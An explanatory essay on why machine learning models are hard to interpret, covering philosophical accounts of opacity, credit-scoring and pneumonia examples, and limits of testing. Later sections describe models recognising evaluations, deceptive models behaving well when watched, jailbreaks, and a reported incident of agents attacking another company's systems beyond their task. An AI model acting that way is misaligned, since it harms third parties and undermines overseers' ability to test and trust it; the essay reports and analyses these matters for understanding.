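# Interpretability, trust and control: why researchers cannot fully know what a machine learning model is doing

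## In what sense does nobody know what a model is doing?

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand, for a given purpose, how a machine learning model produces its outputs. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a computer worked out from data, whereas a conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. Lenders use machine learning models to score loan applicants, and doctors use them to read scans. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are very large machine learning models that produce text. A system is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know how it works, and people often call such a system a "black box".

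Opacity matters because people who rely on a model want to know when it will be right, and people responsible for it want to predict, limit and correct what it does. Researchers disagree about whether either aim requires knowledge of the model's inner workings. They also disagree about whether to look for that knowledge in the model itself, in separate tools that analyse its decisions, or in direct study of the numbers inside it.

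*Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that even computer scientists struggle to understand why an AI application gives a certain output for a given input, and why some models do so well on new data. Yet they wrote the training program and can print out every number in the finished model. "Nobody knows what the model is doing" is therefore true only in the sense that nobody fully understands why it behaves as it does.

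### Training and programming

The creators of a traditional rule-based program fully determine what it will predict. In machine learning, the creators specify only how the program learns to make predictions (Beisbart and Räz, 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). Most models that people call opaque are neural networks, which consist of one simple calculation repeated many times.

The unit of that calculation is the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function that works roughly like a threshold. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. The architecture specifies how many neurons there are, how they connect, and which function they apply to the sum, but not the weights. As Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How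 Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, an architecture therefore defines a family of possible networks, and training picks out one of them.

In the standard case, developers start with arbitrary weights and a large set of examples with known correct answers. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. An algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The developers then test the network on examples they held back. If it does well, they use it; if not, they change some settings and train again. For a language model, the examples are mostly stretches of text, and the correct answer is whatever came next. Nobody decides what a particular weight is for. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ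 with every input.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in pictures, and that students learn in class what those lines do. But the trained network has millions of weights. Although researchers can inspect any weight or activation, they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the numbers.

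Lillicrap and Kording are confident that practitioners understand the training code. Stein and Raidl are less sure that this amounts to understanding training. They distinguish prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns the finished network has learned, from learning opacity, which is not knowing how its weights developed. A network's designers may not understand the learning process even though they have full access to it. For example, researchers are still trying to explain benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data but still predicts new cases well. The two positions are compatible, because a person can know exactly how one training step changes the weights and have little idea where millions of steps will lead.

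The makers of a model know its architecture, its training procedure, every weight and, for any input they run, every activation. They cannot explain why it gave the output it did, and they do not know what it would do on inputs nobody has tried. They can try any one of these inputs, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces can receive about 10^94 different prompts of just twenty pieces, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Any claim about the untried inputs has to rely on a general understanding of the model or on the assumption that they resemble the tried ones. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts language models among the systems that are opaque both in practice and in principle, and names unpredictability for users as one consequence.

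### A credit score, calculated twice

Credit scoring shows the difference on a small scale. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs, and cites interpretability as a reason. The inputs include the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments.

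Take an invented lender that uses only those three. Training has produced this formula, with age in years and debt as a fraction of available credit:

score = 1 + 0.2 × age − 3 × debt − 0.8 × late payments

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability of repayment, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), so a score of zero means 50 per cent. The lender approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with accounts six years old on average, a debt ratio of 0.5 and one late payment scores 1 + 1.2 − 1.5 − 0.8 = −0.1, a probability of about 47 per cent, and the lender refuses the loan. The sum contains the reasons for the refusal. Without the late payment, the score would have been 0.7 and the lender would have approved the loan. The same formula applies to everyone, so a late payment lowers any applicant's score by 0.8, whatever else is in the file.

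Now the lender trains a tiny network for the same task, with three neurons between the inputs and the score. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

| | Weight on age | Weight on debt | Weight on late payments | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | −0.2 | 3 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

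score = 0.1 + neuron 1 − 0.8 × neuron 2 − 0.9 × neuron 3

For the same applicant, the three activations are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, and the score is −0.15, so the lender refuses again. If the applicant asks why this time, the lender could truthfully answer that neuron 3 had an activation of 0.7, but that wouldn't help the applicant understand the decision. Neuron 1 looks a bit like creditworthiness and neuron 2 a bit like its opposite, but neuron 3 rises with older accounts and more debt and falls with late payments, and no ordinary word covers that combination. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) makes the general point that the variables inside a network, unlike its inputs and outputs, typically have no meaning.

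The effect of a late payment can no longer be read off either. For this applicant, it lowers the score from 0.32 to −0.15. For a second applicant, with accounts two years old and a debt ratio of 0.9, it raises the score from −2.94 to −2.81. Neuron 1 outputs zero for that person, so the late payment affects the score only through the other two neurons, subtracting 0.32 through one and adding 0.45 through the other. Nobody at the lender chose this reversal, and nobody would notice it by looking down the table, although every number behind it is visible.

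An analyst could still completely understand a network with sixteen numbers by writing out every combination of neuron states. Each neuron is either at zero or above it, which gives at most eight combinations, and within each one the network reduces to a simple sum like the lender's first formula. But the number of possible combinations doubles with every neuron added, and working networks have far too many neurons for anyone to write out every combination.

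### Not allowed to look, unable to look, looking without understanding

The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave the best-known account of where opacity comes from in 2016, and each of her three sources applies to a different person dealing with the lender's network. The refused applicant can't see the model because the lender keeps it secret. A loan officer with permission to open the file may lack the expertise to understand it. The engineer who built the network has both access and training, but still faces what Burrell describes as a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

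These cases call for different remedies. A court or regulator can end secrecy, and an expert can stand in for the loan officer, but neither helps the engineer. Public argument often confuses the cases. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), a blog post, the self-described armchair researcher James Henry objects to a conference slide declaring that AIs are black boxes because no one fully understands them. Henry argues that people who reach a language model only through a company's interface cannot see inside it, while those who hold the weights can read its internal state layer by layer but lack a mature science of what the readings mean. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped completely in the 1980s and whose wiring they still argue about. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related complaint about public oversight,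 that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

A computation can also be too long for anyone to follow, which is a plainer obstacle than lacking permission or understanding. Most philosophers in this area start from the definition of opacity in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity on this definition is always relative to a person, and Humphreys allows that a step in a mathematical proof may matter to one reader and be too trivial to count for another. In a 2019 paper,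 the philosophers Boge and Paul Grünke added a further level, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements nobody can know.

Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through more steps than any person or group could check. Beisbart and Räz apply the idea to neural networks, where people cannot follow, in a reasonable time, the calculations that train the network or those that turn a single input into an output.

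Even a short computation may be opaque. Anyone can follow the arithmetic of the lender's small network in a minute or two. The network is transparent in Humphreys's sense if the "relevant elements" are only the steps of that arithmetic, but opaque if they include what neuron 3 stands for. Humphreys later introduced a separate term, representational opacity, for the way neural networks represent their subject in a form that people cannot scrutinise. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) concludes from this that scientists lose some control over the outputs, since no one can tell how the model accounts for the phenomenon it is about.

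### Transparency of what?

Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out the same weakness in Humphreys's account. Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that this could take longer than a human lifetime for a large program, and that even someone who finished might be unable to say how the steps combine to produce the result or how much each one contributed.

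Creel instead asks which level of a system someone knows. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of one particular run, including the machine and the data. She argues that a person can have any of these without the others, and her examples support this. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were meant to calculate but lacked structural transparency, and found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, an error in the run that reading the code would not reveal.

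Creel's scheme identifies fairly precisely what analysts don't know about a neural network. They know the algorithm that did the training, and with the weights and an input they can trace every neuron's response through to the final classification, at least in a smaller network. But they lack functional transparency of the *learned* algorithm, the procedure that training produced and nobody wrote.

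For Lillicrap and Kording, understanding a network means having a compact description of it. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Someone who knows those rules understands the game in a way that someone with a list of all the games does not. They doubt that networks trained on complicated tasks have any such short description, because the training data comes from a world full of detail that can't be compressed. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is a little more hopeful. It accepts that some trained networks may have no satisfying description, but considers it reasonable to expect *some* description shorter than the full list of weights and activations. Even a much shorter description, though, could be far too long for a person to take in.

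Computer scientists more often use Lipton's vocabulary. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is whatever else people can learn about a decision after the model has made it. Under transparency he puts three properties:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
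- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to say, for instance, that it will always arrive at a single solution.

The lender's formula has all three properties. The small network is simulatable, but it is not decomposable because of neuron 3, and its training lacks the guarantees that exist for linear models. Creel would add that simulating one decision achieves little, because an analyst who has traced one applicant's path knows little about the paths of the others.

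Lipton's scheme does not always favor simple formulas. No one can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who took a positive weight at face value could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

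A post-hoc explanation can be, for example, a written justification, a picture that highlights the influential parts of an image, or a list of similar past cases. Such explanations are attractive because developers can keep an accurate but opaque model and explain its decisions afterwards. Lipton warns that developers who tune these explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He also notes that people have none of the three kinds of transparency. A human loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but the process that produced the reasons may not be the one that produced the refusal.

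## Why would trust and control require interpretability?

A loan officer who relies on a model's credit scores takes a risk, because a wrong score can lead to a loan that the applicant never repays. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust exists only where there is such a risk. The paper defines trust with respect to a "contract", meaning something specific the model should do, such as predicting repayment correctly or treating applicants of different races equally. A person trusts a model with a contract if they believe the model can fulfil it and accept the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact fulfil the contract.

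Trust is *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. One way to check is to make the model worse and see whether people trust it less. If the loan officer trusts the scores because the software has a polished screen, they would trust a worse model behind the same screen just as much. That trust is unwarranted, even if the original model is good.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how the model reasons and finding that its reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning. *Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, in tests or over a long track record. Since extrinsic trust is possible, anyone who says trust requires interpretability has to show that behaviour is sometimes not enough. If interpretability only makes faults quicker or easier to find, it is useful but not necessary. The same applies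 to control, the ability to predict, limit and correct what a system does.

### What a score leaves out

Developers usually choose between models by a score, such as the share of test cases that a model gets right. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that for many tasks the score omits part of what people want. A model can do badly on that part without lowering its score, so people have to check it another way. If they can see the model's reasons, they can judge whether those reasons are sound.

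Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap *incompleteness* and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but not the effect of a requirement that nobody wrote down. One example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol levels but ignores whether patients are likely to keep to the treatment. Another is a lender that wants its model to be fair but can't turn everything it means by "fair" into a formula. They argue that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use, as with sorting letters by postal code.

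A pneumonia project from the mid-1990s shows how much a model's score can leave out. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict each patient's risk of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

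The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of death. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a first-hand account, the doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The data therefore reflected asthmatics' risk after this treatment, but the researchers needed to know their risk without it. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care they needed.

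The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and judged them too risky to use on patients. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or to a positive number.

Testing the networks on held-back patients would not have exposed the fault, because the asthmatics among those patients had also received intensive care, so the rule made predictions for them more accurate. Collecting better data would have meant changing the care that asthmatics received, which would usually be unethical. A doctor who already suspected a problem could have found it without understanding the network, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predicted risks. But someone would have had to think of asthma first, whereas people could find the problem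 in the readable rules without suspecting anything in advance.

Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls a later pneumonia model with the same pattern a good one for health insurers, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients actually get. The model's accuracy is the same for both uses, so the accuracy score doesn't show that a model suitable for an insurer would be dangerous in a hospital.

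The pneumonia case shows that developers need something besides the score, but not that they always need interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations only one of the ways to reveal what a score leaves out. If developers can write down the missing requirement, as researchers have done for some kinds of fairness and privacy, they can test for it directly. The case for interpretability is much stronger when nobody has thought of the requirement, because nobody can design a test for it.

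### What ten thousand clean tests show

Even with a complete list of requirements, testing could miss rare failures. Suppose developers test a model on 10,000 independent cases and it never fails. If its probability of failing on any one case is p, the chance of it passing every test is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. A model at that limit would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses.

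The true failure rate could be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. A model that fails once in a million uses would pass all 10,000 tests about 99 times out of 100, and would then fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, developers would need about three billion tests without a failure. A thousand failures are harmless if they are spelling mistakes, but even one may cause harm if it gives a user working instructions for a chemical weapon.

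These numbers are realistic for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. They also show that developers can do better than counting failures, still without looking inside the model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a query once and answer it on another attempt. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of an answer for every test query. If p is now the highest such probability to expect among n queries, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

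When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, 10,000 tests would allow forecasts for ten million uses, well short of a billion. Ten queries are also a small sample for predicting the most extreme cases.

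The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid the need for samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure of the learned algorithm, even if no one has ever seen the model fail. This is still a research plan, but someone who knows why a model refuses dangerous requests might be able to say something about how it would handle requests that nobody has tried. Ordinary testing is enough for common or minor failures. When a failure is both very rare and unacceptable, developers need evidence beyond a count of clean tests, and interpretability might provide it.

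### When the model recognises the test

The 0.03 per cent bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A lender that tests its model during a boom will see different applicants in a recession. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that extrinsic trust is trust in the evaluation, so it is only as good as the match between the evaluation and real use.

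Language models make this match harder to achieve because they can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript they asked up to five questions, such as whether its main purpose was to get something useful done or to evaluate the model. The models' AUC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

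This experiment measures what models can do when asked, which Li and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted. It doesn't show that models act on what they notice, but Li and colleagues cite evidence from other researchers that some do. In those experiments, changing the activations linked to test awareness also changed the models' safety-relevant behaviour.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 10,000 tests without a failure bound its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests. Another million tests of the same kind would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to real use. This is a better argument for needing interpretability than the arithmetic alone, because the problem is no longer a shortage of tests. Developers would have to make their tests indistinguishable from real use, monitor the model in real use, or look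 for evidence inside it.

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment stress-testing, the search for ways a model's behaviour could depart from what its developers intend. On 1 September 2026 he wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*) and that auditors would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones, to keep up. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said that he was very worried about future ones.

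Hubinger's remark is an expert's judgement, but published results support it. Developers increasingly use a second language model to question the one they want to release. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, report that these automated auditors often produce unrealistic investigations and largely fail against models that researchers have deliberately made hard to catch. They then trained a small auditor to do as well as a much stronger one, using only conversations with the models under investigation. So some of the difficulty comes from weak auditors, and better ones can reduce it without looking inside the model.

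### Repairing a fault without knowing its cause

Control includes the ability to correct a model after it fails. To do that, developers have to change its weights, usually by training it further, and any change can affect many outputs besides the faulty one. If they don't know what caused the fault, they can't tell which change would remove it without affecting other outputs.

The invented lender's three-neuron network has a fault of this kind: for the applicant with two-year-old accounts, a late payment *raises* the score. An engineer could fix this by changing neuron 3's weight on late payments from −0.5 to zero. That applicant would then score −3.26 with a late payment and −2.94 without one. But an engineer who had found only the source of the reversal could overlook the weight's effect on other applicants. The lender used to approve an applicant with seven-year-old accounts, a debt ratio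 of 0.5 and one late payment, who scored 0.22. After the repair, the same applicant scores −0.23 and the lender refuses.

By contrast, changing the asthma weight in a logistic regression alters the predictions only for people with asthma. The pneumonia researchers could have repaired their neural networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs or by retraining without asthmatic patients. They decided against using the networks because they couldn't find out what *else* needed repair. They thought, for example, that pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment and that a network might have learned to send them home. In his slides, Caruana (2017) asks what other bad patterns the networks had learned that the readable rules had missed.

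Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, so a doctor can look at each curve and correct it. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project hadn't noticed. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and recommended further investigation. The worry about undiscovered faults in the data was therefore reasonable, though nobody ever established what the original networks had learned.

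*Importance of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, claims that people can debug and audit models *only* when they can interpret them. Its example is an image classifier that mistakes some huskies for wolves because of snow in the picture. Someone who knows about the snow can collect pictures of huskies in snow and wolves on grass, but someone who knows only that the classifier gets some huskies wrong might add thousands of husky pictures without snow and not fix the problem.

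Control does not always require interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train ten known faults out of language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents tried out methods and training data and kept what improved scores on public safety benchmarks, without first having to find the cause of a fault inside the network. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and largely preserved the models' general abilities. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

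So if people can describe and measure a fault, they don't need to know its cause to repair it, though knowing the cause helps, sometimes a lot. They still have to judge the repair by test results, and tests have limits. They also can't start until someone has noticed the fault and built a benchmark for it, which is where the pneumonia researchers were stuck.

### Amodei's case against opacity

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the broadest version of the argument. He attributes many of the risks of generative AI, including misaligned models, misuse, and legal barriers that keep AI out of some industries, to opacity. He has a commercial interest in the subject, and the essay says that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in industries that value explanations. He writes that many of these risks would be "much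 easier to address" if models were interpretable, but about misalignment he makes the stronger claim that people will have to see inside models much more clearly.

On misuse, Amodei argues that models know dangerous things and that there are a huge number of ways to trick them into revealing them. At present, developers can discover such a trick, known as a jailbreak, only by trying it. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. Interpretability would help against misuse, but misuse doesn't depend on models being opaque. A model that people understood perfectly could still contain dangerous knowledge, and Amodei notes that users can strip the safeguards from a model when a company publishes its weights.

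The legal barrier creates a real but narrow need for interpretability. Amodei's example is mortgage assessment, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. However accurate a model is, a lender can't use it without an acceptable explanation, but the lender can meet the requirement by choosing a simple formula instead of a neural network. Amodei also mentions financial and safety-critical uses in which a few mistakes could do great harm. Companies hold back from these uses because they can't set limits on a model's errors, which is again the problem of rare failures.

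In discussing misalignment, Amodei assumes that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, even if nobody intended it. A deceptive model would behave well whenever it expected people to be watching, so good behaviour would be weak evidence that a model is safe. Amodei compares asking a model about its intentions to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, so he warns developers against training models directly on its results, because a model could then learn to look safe on the inside as well.

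This argument establishes a need for interpretability only if its premise is true and no other evidence is good enough. Amodei wrote in 2025 that there was no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world settings, and he described interpretability as one safeguard among several. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to be solving a benchmark attacked another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. According to VandeHei and Allen, one agent had written that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. Investigators learned this from the agent's reasoning text, the steps a language model writes out before it answers or acts, and did not have to decode its activations.

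Written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability researchers have turned to present-day safety work partly because they expect models to do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

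## Can a system be trusted without being understood?

People rely on many things they don't understand. Few airline passengers could explain a jet engine, but its engineers can, and the passengers in effect trust them. Relying on a system that *nobody* understands is harder to justify, though doctors have done it for a long time.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases like these to argue that medical AI should not have to be explainable. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his reasoning that doctors often have no theory to explain why their treatments work, so there is no reason to hold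 AI to a higher standard. London also puts accuracy first because a less accurate system leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London adds that explanations can mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. Both treatments had a plausible rationale, and researchers discovered the error only by counting outcomes.

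London would therefore treat a model like a drug. Regulators would allow it for specific tasks after trials against current practice, and discourage other uses. On this view, the pneumonia networks needed a trial of how hospitals meant to use them, which was to decide whom to send home. Such a trial could have exposed the problem with asthmatics even though nobody could read the networks, but only by sending asthmatics home and counting how many died. The readable rules revealed the problem without a trial.

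The comparison with drugs has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can go out of date. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly rates doubtful cancer scans as serious when the patient lives near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps recommending serious treatment. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone, and because those patients survive, each operation looks like a success. Only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment.

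Accuracy also matters only if it improves the final decision. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They did no better with the advice mostly because they stuck to their own answers when the system disagreed. This is a reason to test the doctor and the model together, as London's trials would. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". Whether that preference is lethal depends on how doctors perform with each kind of system, not on the model's accuracy alone.

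### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the argument a general form. Like Humphreys, they write about computer simulations. Their starting point is reliabilism, the philosophical view that people have justification for a belief if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso, the next cup will probably be good too. If an unreliable machine makes one, that was luck. For simulations, this becomes:

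P(next result is right | the simulation is reliable) > P(next result is right | an unreliable simulation got lucky)

A scientist with a reliable simulation can therefore have good reason to believe its results without following the steps.

Standard reliabilism doesn't require the scientist to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek's version, *computational reliabilism*, does require reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources of them:

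- *Verification and validation*: verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. One team did this with two epidemic models, one of which simulated individual Italians.
- *A history of successful and unsuccessful uses*.
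- *Expert knowledge*, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

Each source needs its own justification, since a bad verification method proves nothing. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justifications ends.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medical AI, but it fits neural networks less well than simulations. Researchers can check a simulation against the equations it should solve, whereas nobody wrote down the procedure that a network learned. They can verify the training code, but their reasons for trusting the trained network come mostly from how it behaves. Durán and Jongsma accept that the four sources need adjusting for AI and suggest transparency as an additional one, calling it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues note that this seems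 to contradict the paper's main claim, that reliability does not require transparency.

Reliabilism asks for more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality. Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. If an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, two doctors can both believe the warning, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

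A good record still leaves doubt about any single case. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, discusses this problem for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. By 2020 the main public database held about 170,000 structures, most of them found by experiment. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, and scientists mostly use these predictions without checking them first. One objection to calling them knowledge is an analogy with a lottery, where someone with one ticket in a million knows that the odds are terrible but doesn't *know* that this ticket will lose. Zakharova still counts the predictions as scientific knowledge, because science as a whole relies on them successfully. The question hardly matters for drug discovery, because a wrong structure wastes some work and later laboratory tests can catch the resulting failures. It matters more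 to a patient about to have surgery based on a single prediction.

### Other ways to the same ends

Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is usually a means to an end, and that there may be other means. People can justify their beliefs by appealing to a reliable process, and they can work to prevent discrimination by looking at the distribution of a model's decisions. For example, the invented lender could compare how often it refuses men and women with similar files, without knowing what neuron 3 stands for. This works well when people know which groups to compare, but not for faults that nobody has thought of.

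Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, claiming that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen divides access to a model into four levels. At level 0, people don't know that the model exists. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only to a limited extent, at level 2 they can run it on anything they like, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen defines trust in terms of a contract. Whether a model will fulfil its contract depends on its behaviour, which people at level 2 can measure on any task and any data, so they don't need level 3.

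Shen also thinks level 3 is not enough without level 2, except for simple models and contracts. Programmers test complicated software even after reading the code, and regulators want drug trials as well as a theory of how the drug works. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned users about bugs in a program because he had "only proved it correct, not tried it".

The argument that level 2 is enough is weaker than it looks. People who can try any input may still miss the inputs that matter, and Shen concedes that reaching trust this way can take enormous effort. Shen also concedes that interpretability can reduce how much data is needed and help when people haven't fully specified the contract.

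Shen also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, if the input includes any random numbers the model uses. This is true of a language model in principle, but it doesn't make tests representative. A model that distinguishes tests from real use can behave well in one and badly in the other without violating this assumption, because the inputs are different. Testers would need to reproduce the real inputs, including every web page, message and file that an agent might come across.

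### Are people any less opaque?

Nobody can inspect the neural processes behind a loan officer's decision. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Human decisions about loans or the risk of reoffending often depend on intuition and first impressions. Psychologists have found in experiments that people are frequently wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they argue that the explanation should give reasons, as people do when they explain decisions to each other, and needn't describe a system's "innards".

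In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Critics have attacked both premises.

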